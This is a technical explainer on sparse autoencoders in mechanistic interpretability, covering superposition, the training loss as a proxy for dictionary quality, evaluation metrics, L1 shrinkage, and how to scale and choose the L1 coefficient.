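# The Sparse Autoencoder Training Loss as a Measure of Dictionary Quality, and How to Choose the L1 Coefficient

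## Background: sparse autoencoders and the missing measure of quality

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, using a few active units from a very large set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, train SAEs because many of these units match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Training reduces a loss, which is the error in reconstructing the larger network's activity plus a penalty on how active the SAE's units are. The loss is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell whether the units explain the model well, and researchers have often used the loss as a proxy.

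### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each layer holds an activation vector for every token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they can learn little about what the model is representing from the fact that one of them is active.

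The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents features (properties of its input) as directions in the space of activation vectors, using more directions than the space has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in a tiny network trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

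Features whose directions are not at right angles interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Rare features seldom fire together, which limits the interference, and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of noise. Larger spaces also have far more room than two dimensions suggest. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their demonstration.

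### How an SAE takes an activation vector apart

If superposition holds, each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few of many possible feature directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write this as x = Σⱼ aⱼgⱼ, where the gⱼ are the unknown true directions and most of the weights aⱼ are zero. Recovering the directions and weights from the activations is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. The vector of weights is longer than the activation vector, so recovering it is possible only because most of its entries are known to be zero. Even then, solving the problem exactly is NP-hard.

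An SAE is a cheap approximation. Bricken and colleagues chose it over stronger classical algorithms partly because it copes with billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might dig out structure which the language model, whose own layers are about as simple as an SAE's encoder, could never use. For an activation vector x with n entries and an SAE with m hidden units, their version is:

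$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d+W_d\,\mathbf{f}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1\Big]$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset b_d from the input, multiplies by the m × n weight matrix W_e, adds a second offset b_e, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result f has one entry for each hidden unit, or latent. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the n × m matrix W_d is a direction, and the set of columns is the dictionary. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of b_d and the active latents' columns, each scaled by its latent's activation. The third line is the training loss, where 𝔼 is the average over the set X of training vectors. Its first term is the reconstruction error,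 and its second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by the L1 coefficient λ. This coefficient sets how much reconstruction accuracy training trades for sparsity.

Two details of the loss affect comparisons between runs. The first is how the error is scaled. The implementation of Bricken and colleagues averages the error over the n entries of the vector but sums the penalty over latents. With n = 512, as in their model, a coefficient of 0.004 under that convention equals one of about 2 under a summed error, so a value of λ can't be interpreted without knowing the convention. The second is the length of the decoder columns. Without a constraint on length, an SAE could halve its penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged by halving every activation and doubling every column. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every column's length at one. *Scaling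 Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) lets column lengths vary and multiplies each activation in the penalty by its column's length.

Researchers have since modified the design in several ways. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe the main variants:

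- Gated SAEs decide which latents are active separately from how strongly they fire.
- TopK SAEs keep a fixed number k of latents for each input and drop the penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs share one budget of active latents across a batch of inputs, so that some inputs get more than others.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn the threshold that an activation must pass before it counts.
- Matryoshka SAEs add up the losses of nested dictionaries, so that the first few latents must reconstruct the input without help from the rest.

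### What researchers measure

Reconstruction MSE is the squared distance between x and x̂, averaged over the data. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Unlike the L1 penalty, it ignores how large the activations are. If three latents fire on a token at 2, 0.5 and 0.1, the token has an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 2.6.

Since a small error in the wrong direction could still wreck the model's predictions, researchers also splice x̂ into the running language model in place of x and watch its next-token loss, which is a different quantity from the SAE's training loss. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define loss recovered as

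$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}}-H_0}$$

where H_orig is the model's ordinary next-token loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and H₀ its loss with the activations set to zero. If those losses were 3.00, 3.21 and 4.00, the SAE would have recovered 79%.

A latent's feature density is the fraction of tokens on which it fires, and the densities of all the latents add up to L0. A latent is dead if it never fires over a large sample, whose size is a convention. Templeton and colleagues used ten million tokens and found that about 2% of the latents were dead in an SAE with one million latents, 35% in one with four million, and 65% in one with 34 million.

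Automated interpretability scores are meant to measure directly how understandable a latent is. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires, writes a description, and then uses only that description to predict the latent's activations on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A latent described as firing on the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Karvonen and colleagues use a simpler variant in which the model predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions.

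### No answer key

None of these numbers measures whether a dictionary is right. Nobody has a list of the features inside a language model to check a dictionary against, as a developer can check an image classifier against labelled photographs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives this as the reason the whole field uses proxies, which are easily measured quantities that stand in for the one that matters.

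Quality is hard to measure partly because there is no satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were satisfied with none. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only concepts that people understand, which excludes anything a model may have discovered that people have not. The third, which they used while admitting it was slightly circular, counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This doesn't help someone judge a finished dictionary for a network of ordinary size.

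Good reconstruction with few active latents does not prove that a dictionary is good either. Karvonen and colleagues point to the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. It could reconstruct perfectly by storing every activation vector as its own dictionary entry, but a reader would learn nothing about the model.

### The search for a score in 2023

Bricken and colleagues wanted a measure of dictionary quality comparable to test loss in ordinary machine learning. Their setting was about as favourable as a language model allows. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons.

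Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) proposed that features might be the simplest factorisation of the activations. The team wrote the activations as a product A = SD, where S is the sparse codes and D is the dictionary, and measured the information needed to describe both matrices. They sorted each matrix's entries into a histogram of 100 bins and summed the entries' surprisals, which are higher for rarer bins. A larger dictionary takes more information to describe and a sparser code takes less, so the total might indicate the correct number of features. To test this on synthetic data, the team randomly projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions, ran dictionary learning at many sizes and L1 coefficients, and plotted error against total information. The curves "bounced" at the true number of features, where dictionaries offered the best trade-off between error and information.

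The metric failed on the transformer's activations. Total information did not generally correlate with sparsity or with how interpretable the latents seemed, and runs with low reconstruction error but an L0 in the hundreds could score better than sparser runs with higher error. The layer has only 512 neurons, so a description that needs hundreds of active latents per token is hardly easier to interpret than the neurons themselves.

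Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) revived this idea in *Interpretability as Compression*. They bound the description length of one token's code by roughly L0 × (B + log₂D), where B is the number of bits needed for each activation and D is the number of latents. For an SAE on the language model GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7-bit activations, the bound is 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the raw activations. For the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token sequence, the paper reports 13,993 bits, but it multiplies by B where the formula adds B. The formula gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE's code is still the shortest, but the comparison is unfair because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing.

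Ayonrinde and colleagues also compare only SAEs with the same reconstruction error, which rules out the trade-off with reconstruction error that made the 2023 metric fail. On images of handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest description had latents resembling pen strokes, while sparser SAEs had memorised whole digits and denser ones had learned small fragments. This is encouraging, but they ran the selection procedure on digits and not on a language model.

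Bricken and colleagues had no single score for dictionary quality, so they used four guides, of which they trusted manual inspection most. One author scored 412 activation ranges from 162 neurons and latents on a 14-point rubric, without knowing which were neurons and which were latents. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it, and the median range for a latent scored 12. However, inspection is slow, and some latents looked like nonsense until the team had studied them at length.

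Feature density was much quicker to check. In many runs, the densities formed two humps when plotted on a logarithmic scale. In one case, the humps were around one token in 100,000 and one in ten million. Almost all latents in the higher-density hump were interpretable, but almost none were in the lower-density hump, which the team took for an artefact of training. In their main dictionary, A/1, 292 of the 4,096 latents had these ultralow densities and another 168 were dead, so they set aside about 11% before further analysis. The method works less well for large dictionaries trained with a large L1 coefficient, because the humps often overlap.

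Researchers used reconstruction loss as a third guide, reasoning that a dictionary must at least reproduce the layer it is meant to explain. A/1 recovered 79% of the language-model loss, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. Both figures overstate how well the SAE reconstructs the layer, because the baseline is a model with the whole layer deleted, which performs especially poorly. They also don't measure whether the latents that recover the loss are interpretable.

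Toy models were the only cases in which the true features were known. The AI company Conjecture, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, had already built artificial activations from known features and tested whether an autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is a later, much larger test of this kind, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated and many arranged in hierarchies. It scores recovery by pairing dictionary columns one to one with true feature directions and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. Such tests can expose a bad method, but a good result applies to a language model only to the extent that the synthetic data resembles the model's activations. They have also shown that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026),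 several SAE designs explained 67–73% of the variance in synthetic activations but found almost none of the true features.

One of Bricken and colleagues' controls counts against automated interpretability, which they described as a strong candidate to replace all this. They shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The latents from the shuffled model had a higher median automated score than those from the real one, although human scoring favoured the real model. Many of the shuffled model's latents each fired on only one particular token, which made them easy to describe.

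The team described itself as "wandering in the dark", and later benchmarks have only partly helped. Chanin audited six of the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite, and found two unfit for use because at some settings their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE was better. The other four were noisier or less able to separate similar SAEs than the field had assumed, and none separated SAEs as clearly and consistently as plain reconstruction MSE. That consistency is a large part of why the training loss is appealing. Templeton and colleagues adopted it in 2024 as a "useful proxy" for the quality they could not measure.

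## What the loss rewards, and why it was expected to track interpretability

Anthropic made the claim twice in the spring of 2024, first in its April *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal research notes. The notes called the training loss "a useful proxy" for a dictionary's quality. The team had trained SAEs on a four-layer transformer's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Their loss was the reconstruction error plus five times the L1 penalty, and they saw qualitatively similar results with other weightings and with L0 in place of L1.

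In May, Templeton and colleagues added a condition, "a reasonable choice of the L1 coefficient". They had observed that dictionaries with a low loss at λ = 5 tended to have interpretable features, a lower L0, and fewer dead or otherwise degenerate latents. They reported this from experience rather than from an experiment. Among their own three SAEs, the larger ones reached lower losses but had far more dead latents, so the observation about dead latents may hold only among dictionaries of similar size.

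The team hedged the claim both times. In April they warned that losses at different L1 coefficients are not comparable, and said they chose the coefficients that gave the most useful features for later analysis. So someone has to judge features directly before the loss can serve as a proxy. They also advised readers to keep inspecting features, because the link between loss and usefulness "is imperfect and may break down at sufficient scale". A companion note on training methods acknowledged that the work had focused on lowering the loss and "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective".

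In May they had "little confidence" that the proxy was optimal, and thought that another coefficient or a different objective might be better. In their discussion of limitations, they also said they did not know how to trade reconstruction error against sparsity, or how to recognise a good trade. They could rigorously study how to lower the loss, but it was unclear whether this got at "the fundamental thing we care about".

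### The argument in steps

Neither document explains at length why a low loss should go with interpretable features. The reasoning is spread across Bricken and colleagues and an older literature on sparse coding, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A model represents features as directions, so each activation vector is a weighted sum of them. This is an assumption about the model.
2. Only a few features are active on any one token. This is also an assumption about the model.
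3. If few enough features are active, the vector determines which ones they are and how strong, even when there are more features than dimensions. This is mathematics, but it holds only under certain conditions.
4. Finding the smallest set of active features is intractable, and minimising L1 often gives the same answer. This is mathematics too, again with conditions.
5. People can understand the directions that come out. This is an assumption, and the mathematics has no bearing on it.

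If all of this holds, an SAE that reconstructs well with a small L1 penalty has probably found something close to the model's real features.

### Whether features are linear and sparse

The evidence for linear features is decent but incomplete. Bricken and colleagues cite word embeddings, where researchers found meaningful directions long before SAEs, and a dispute over a network trained on the board game Othello. The network seemed to be a counterexample when researchers looked for "black piece here" and "white piece here", but it turned out to have linear features for "current player's piece" and "other player's piece".

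Templeton and colleagues were "pretty persuaded" that features and superposition were a useful theory, but said it was still not well tested. They thought it plausible that some features are curves or surfaces in activation space (higher-dimensional manifolds) instead of single directions. An SAE would have to divide a curve among several latents to cover it, so a good reconstruction would not give one latent per feature.

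Bricken and colleagues support the sparsity assumption with a long-standing hypothesis that many natural variables are sparse, and with the few language-model features that researchers already understood. Arabic script, for example, made up 0.13% of their training tokens. This argument is reasonable for features of that kind, but it doesn't give the number of features active at once. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) contrast SAEs with classical signal processing, where the sparsity level is a fixed property of the data. In an SAE, the researcher usually chooses the sparsity level by setting the L1 coefficient.

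### When a sparse code is recoverable

Suppose first that the dictionary is known and only the weights must be found, a problem called compressed sensing. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies give the standard result for a random dictionary in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (2011). Minimising L1 recovers a vector with k nonzero entries out of N exactly, with high probability, from about 2e·k·ln(N/k) measurements. In this case, the measurements are the dimensions of the activation vector. For 512 dimensions and 4,096 latents, the sizes in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, the formula gives a limit of about 17 active features. This is only a rough guide, because a model's feature directions are not random and its activations are noisy.

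An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well, which is harder. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions under which the data determine the features even when there are more features than dimensions. These include a limit on how many features each data point contains and a requirement that there be at least as many data points as features. When the conditions fail, isolating individual features is harder and can be impossible.

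*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an SAE fails to recover the true features. Three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the opposing pair mostly cancels and the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's activations are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the first feature look strongest when it was the weakest. Cui and colleagues leave the L1 penalty out of their analysis, but it would not help here, because the wrong code reconstructs the vector perfectly and has an L1 of 0.7, compared with 2.3 for the true code. They prove full recovery only for extremely sparse features, which almost never fire together.

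Reconstruction error alone is an even weaker guide. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed that the reconstruction loss has many solutions when there are more latents than features, even if the features are linear and sparse. In one synthetic case, the error was close to zero although the learned directions matched none of the four true ones.

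The L1 penalty rules out some of these solutions. If every decoder column has length one, the triangle inequality implies that a code's L1 norm is at least the length of the vector it reconstructs, with equality only when all the active columns point the same way. When a feature fires alone, the exact code with the lowest L1 norm therefore uses one latent whose decoder column points along that feature, and a rotated dictionary that needs two latents has a higher loss. This is a good theoretical reason to use the full loss as a guide instead of reconstruction error, but the argument depends on features firing alone reasonably often. When two features usually fire together, one merged latent can have a lower loss than two separate ones.

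### Why L1 stands in for L0

Minimising L0 directly would mean searching through sets of latents, and there are more than 10⁵³ ways to choose 20 latents from 4,096. Gradient descent cannot help either. L0 stays constant as an activation shrinks and then jumps when the activation reaches zero, so it has no useful slope. L1 has a slope everywhere above zero. For a fixed dictionary, squared error plus L1 is also convex, which means that any minimum a search reaches is a global one. (Training the whole SAE is not a convex problem, because the dictionary changes too.)

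A penalty on squared activations would also be convex, but it would not give sparse codes. For example, a dictionary might have three columns of length one, pointing along the first axis, the second axis and the diagonal between them. To rebuild the vector (1, 1), the diagonal column alone needs an L1 of 1.41, whereas the other two together need an L1 of 2. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squares uses all three columns, with activations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71. Lewicki and Sejnowski made the same comparison with an overcomplete set of three directions in two dimensions, and described L1 as essentially selecting a subset of the columns.

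L1 selects the right subset only if the inactive columns are not too correlated with the active ones. Chaudhry and colleagues built synthetic dictionaries of 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. All the methods they tried worked reasonably well when the directions were unrelated, but the standard ones became unstable when the directions shared a large common component. They write that the condition on correlation is "necessarily violated" in overcomplete dictionaries for language models. That seems too strong if overcompleteness is the only reason, since the random dictionaries of compressed sensing are also overcomplete and can satisfy the condition. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that how well L1 works on a language model depends on how correlated the model's features are, which nobody can measure without already having the features.

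The loss also depends on the encoder, so two SAEs with equally good dictionaries can have different losses. For each token and a fixed dictionary, finding the activations that minimise the loss is an optimisation problem known in statistics as the lasso. An SAE has to approximate the solution in a single pass through one layer, so its loss is usually higher than the lasso optimum for the same dictionary and can't be lower.

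### The loss as noise plus a prior

The same loss also has a probabilistic derivation, which comes from research on vision. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse code on natural images, and it learned small, oriented patterns. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) compares these patterns with the responses of cells in the visual cortex and considers codes with more elements than input dimensions. The learned patterns were an early reason to expect sparsity to produce meaningful parts, since the researchers had not specified what the algorithm should find.

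Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, gives the derivation. Assume that each vector is a sum of dictionary columns plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every coordinate. Assume also that the activations are independent and that their probability falls off exponentially with size, at a rate β. For activations of either sign this is the Laplace distribution, and for an SAE's non-negative activations it is the positive half. The negative logarithm of the joint probability, multiplied by 2σ², is

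$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+2\sigma^2\beta\sum_i f_i+\text{constant}$$

This is the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²β. A large λ corresponds to noisy data, or to a prior belief that activations are small. The constant depends on σ and β, so it cancels when we compare SAEs of the same size at the same λ, but not when λ differs. This is one way to understand Anthropic's warning about comparing losses across coefficients.

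A proper likelihood would average over every possible set of activations, which is intractable, so Olshausen's derivation uses only the most probable set. He argued that this is reasonable when the noise is small. He also noted that, with this approximation, if training could adjust the prior as well, the prior might drift towards a flat one, because a flat prior allows perfect reconstruction. For an SAE, λ would drift to zero, so a researcher cannot choose the coefficient by minimising the loss.

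L1 recovery depends on the true code having few nonzero entries, not on features following a Laplace distribution. In the noiseless case, the values of the nonzero entries make no difference. Gribonval and colleagues prove that vectors drawn from a Laplace distribution are not even approximately sparse. By their formula, the largest 1% of a long Laplace vector's entries account for only about 16% of its squared length, and the largest 10% for about 60%. In one of Anthropic's April runs, by contrast, an average of 33 out of 131,072 latents (0.025%) were active. The probabilistic reading therefore gives little reason to trust the loss, though it helps to interpret λ.

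### What the loss does to one latent

The effect of the penalty on a single latent is easy to calculate if its column has length one and is perpendicular to all the others. Let a be the amount of the input that lies along the column, and f the latent's activation. The latent's part of the loss is

$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f,\qquad f\ge 0$$

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero when f = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, this value is negative and the best allowed activation is zero, so

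$$f^*=\max\left(0,\;a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The penalty therefore subtracts λ/2 from every active latent, which is called shrinkage, and switches off any latent whose input is below λ/2. With λ = 5 and a = 10, the loss is lowest at an activation of 7.5, where the squared error is 6.25 and the penalty is 37.5, for a total of 43.75. An accurate activation of 10 would give a loss of 50, and leaving the latent off would give 100. The table gives the same calculation for other inputs at λ = 5.

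| Input a | Best activation f | Squared error | Penalty | Total | Total if unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 25 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 37.5 | 43.75 | 100 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 87.5 | 93.75 | 400 |

Overlap between columns changes the amount subtracted. If two active columns have cosine similarity c, the penalty lowers each latent's activation by (λ/2)/(1 + c), so activations shrink less when the columns point in similar directions and more when they partly oppose each other.

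The difference between the last two columns of the table, (a − λ/2)², is how much the latent lowers the loss each time it fires. Multiplying this by the fraction of tokens it fires on gives the reduction in average loss. At λ = 5, a feature with strength 10 on one token in a thousand lowers the average loss by about 0.056, while a feature with strength 3.5 on one token in ten lowers it by 0.1. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, including the weaker, more common feature gives the lower loss, whether or not that feature is interpretable.

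The threshold removes faint interference from other features, which helps, but it also removes real features that are weak. Near the threshold, switching a latent on or off hardly changes the loss, although it changes L0 by one. This probably helps explain an odd result in the April notes. When Anthropic halved the number of latents and trained for twice as long, L0 fell by 30%, although MSE and L1 changed by less than 1%. Two SAEs with nearly the same loss can therefore differ a good deal in how many latents a person has to read for each token.

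Measurements on real activations support part of this derivation. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) describes SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small six-layer language model. The reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the original vectors' length in the first five layers and were almost full length in the last. Wright and Sharkey then retrained the decoder and a scaling factor for each latent without the penalty. In the layer they analysed most closely, the increase in activations was almost uncorrelated with their original strength (−0.08), as expected from a constant subtraction. But it was correlated with how often the latent fired (0.57), which the derivation does not predict.

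Estimates of how much reconstruction error comes from shrinkage vary widely. Wright and Sharkey reduced the error by only 6% when they rescaled the latents and by 9% when they also retrained the decoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a much larger effect from keeping each input's set of active latents fixed and refitting only their strengths. This closed 91% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap and raised activations by nearly a quarter on average. Refitting is more flexible than rescaling, because a single scaling factor can't undo a constant subtraction. At λ = 5, the activation for an input of 10 needs to be multiplied by 1.33, and the activation for an input of 5 by 2. Refitting also corrects encoder errors unrelated to the penalty. The same test on a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, reduced the error somewhat but left the average activation unchanged,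 so the penalty is the likely cause of the rise in the L1 SAE.

Templeton and colleagues thought that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs, whatever the dictionary size or compute. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues designed the gated SAE partly to avoid it, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Shrinkage also makes the loss a less reliable proxy, because part of the reconstruction error is a side effect of the L1 penalty. In the table, every active latent adds 6.25 to the squared error, however well its direction matches a feature.

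### From sparse to interpretable

Bricken and colleagues had three criteria for a useful decomposition: people can interpret when each latent fires, people can interpret its effects on later layers, and the latents together explain much of what the layer does. The training loss bears directly only on the third, and only through the activations, since training never uses the model's output. In a preliminary check on the second, reported in the April notes, Jack Lindsey set latents to zero or doubled them and found that the language model's loss rose more than chance would predict for comparable disturbances. This suggests that the model uses the directions an SAE finds, but Lindsey did not compare dictionaries with different losses.

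Sparsity does not guarantee that a unit has one meaning. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the loss is about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

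SAEs do better here, because they minimise squared error instead of prediction loss. If an SAE with one latent had to reconstruct the same four features as perpendicular unit vectors, the two arrangements would both have an average squared error of 0.5. The L1 penalty would then favour the more interpretable latent, which fires only on A, because it fires half as often.

In a very wide dictionary, the loss can reward storing whole activation vectors instead of separate features. Ignoring the decoder's offset, the triangle inequality implies that the loss for an activation vector of length r is at least λr − λ²/4 whenever r exceeds λ/2. An SAE that stored every activation vector as its own column would reach that minimum, so Karvonen and colleagues' example of a perfect but useless dictionary would also have the lowest possible training loss. No real SAE is close to that size, but a larger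 dictionary has more room to store common combinations of features as single latents. This is a plausible reason for Anthropic's unexplained warning that the proxy might fail at sufficient scale.

Templeton and colleagues also tried replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off for large activations and so should shrink them less. The change improved their proxy metrics but made the features less interpretable "for unknown reasons". They do not name the metrics, and losses under two different penalties are not directly comparable, so the result is stronger evidence against using such metrics to judge a new penalty than against using the loss to compare runs with the same penalty.

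## Choosing the L1 coefficient

Researchers can use the training loss to rank two runs only when both have the same L1 coefficient, λ, so they have to choose λ by some other measure. In practice, this means putting the activations and the error into standard units, training SAEs at several values of λ, and comparing them on that measure.

### Fixing the units

The loss weighs a squared length against λ times a length, so the effect of λ depends on how large the activations are. Suppose someone multiplies every activation vector by a constant c. The SAE can match this by multiplying its two offsets by c, and its latent activations and reconstructions then grow by c too. With a new coefficient λ′, the loss on one vector becomes

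$$\|c\mathbf{x}-c\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda'\|c\,\mathbf{f}\|_1=c^2\Big(\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda'}{c}\|\mathbf{f}\|_1\Big)$$

The expression in brackets equals the original loss when λ′ = cλ, so multiplying the activations by c requires multiplying λ by c. The formula for a single latent gives the same result. At λ = 5, an input of 10 gives an activation of 7.5, which is a quarter too low. Doubling the input to 20 and λ to 10 gives an activation of 15, again a quarter too low. If the input doubles but λ stays at 5, the activation is 17.5, only an eighth too low, so the same λ is a weaker penalty.

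Activation scale differs enough between layers of one model to affect the choice of λ. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a blog post about SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 small, reports that deeper layers have longer activation vectors and that a single λ gave very different levels of sparsity across layers. The post proposes a new architecture that applies tanh to the latent activations and divides the squared error by the square of the layer's average vector length. This removed the correlation between input length and latent activation size, but the new SAEs reconstructed slightly worse and took longer to train. Multiplying each layer's activations by its own constant corrects for the difference in scale between layers without changing the SAE's design.

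The differences can be much larger. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained SAEs on the changes that a small fine-tuning add-on makes to the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For the smallest add-on, the average change had a length of 18 at layer 5 and 321 at layer 38, so the same λ would have been about 18 times weaker at layer 38. Prasanth K divided each layer's vectors by their average length before training and called this step critical.

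The choice of λ also depends on how the code scales the squared error. If the code averages the squared error over the n entries of a vector instead of summing it, λ must be n times smaller to have the same effect, so with n = 512 a coefficient of 5 becomes about 0.0098. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a blog post about SAEs on a one-layer transformer, averages the error and uses coefficients of 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016. Some code also halves the squared error, which halves the equivalent λ.

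One formula covers the conversions for scale and averaging. If a researcher trained with coefficient λ on vectors with n entries and average length r, the equivalent coefficient for vectors rescaled to an average length of √n is

$$\lambda_{\text{std}}=\lambda\cdot\frac{\sqrt{n}}{r}\quad\text{(summed error)},\qquad \lambda_{\text{std}}=\lambda\cdot n\cdot\frac{\sqrt{n}}{r}\quad\text{(averaged error)}$$

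Prasanth K's vectors have 3,584 entries and an average length of one, and the loss sums the squared error. The coefficient of 0.15 therefore corresponds to about 9 in the standard units, which Anthropic uses.

If decoder columns can vary in length, λ keeps its meaning only if the penalty multiplies each activation by its column's length. Halving an activation and doubling its column then leaves the penalty unchanged. Fixing every column's length at one also works but makes training more awkward. Bricken and colleagues first reset the columns to length one after every training step, which discarded part of the step, so the gradient used by their optimiser, Adam, no longer matched the true one. They reduced the loss slightly by removing, before each step, the part of the gradient that would change a column's length. Including column length in the penalty makes this correction unnecessary, and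 Anthropic believed this was its most important improvement since 2023. After training, the team converts the SAE to columns of length one by multiplying each latent's encoder weights and offset by its column's length and dividing the column by that length. This puts the activations of different latents on the same scale without changing the SAE's outputs.

### The April 2024 recipe

The recipe in Anthropic's April 2024 notes uses this loss. The team multiplies the dataset by a single constant so that the average vector length is √n. This is meant to make a given λ mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes. The default λ is 5. The table lists the main settings.

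| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Activation scaling | One constant for the dataset, giving an average length of √n |
| λ | 5, rising linearly from 0 over the first 5% of steps |
| Training steps | 200,000 by default |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Optimiser | Adam (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999), no weight decay, gradient norm clipped to 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 by default, falling linearly to 0 over the last 20% of steps |
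| Initial decoder | Columns in random directions, all of one length (about 0.1) |
| Initial encoder | Transpose of the decoder |
| Initial offsets | 0 |

The team did not test every choice separately and thought some were probably unnecessary. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of these runs, so the recipe leaves out "resampling", the earlier practice of resetting dead latents during training. A month later, Templeton and colleagues used essentially the same method to train larger SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and most of the latents in the largest one were dead.

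With 200,000 steps, λ rises from zero to its full value over the first 10,000. The notes do not explain the gradual start, but *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's guide to the open-source library SAELens, says that raising the penalty slowly often helps to avoid dead latents. This may be because of the λ/2 threshold. The columns point in random directions at the start of training, so few inputs lie far along any of them, and the full penalty would push many latents below the threshold. A latent that is off for every input gets no gradient from the loss, so it tends to stay off. Raising λ slowly gives the columns time to turn towards useful directions before the full penalty applies.

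The library's example run also uses λ = 5, a 5% warm-up and normalised activations, although the guide now labels the L1 design a "legacy architecture". Published SAEs trained with the library come with a file of their training settings, which is worth reading before copying a coefficient because it shows whether the activations were normalised.

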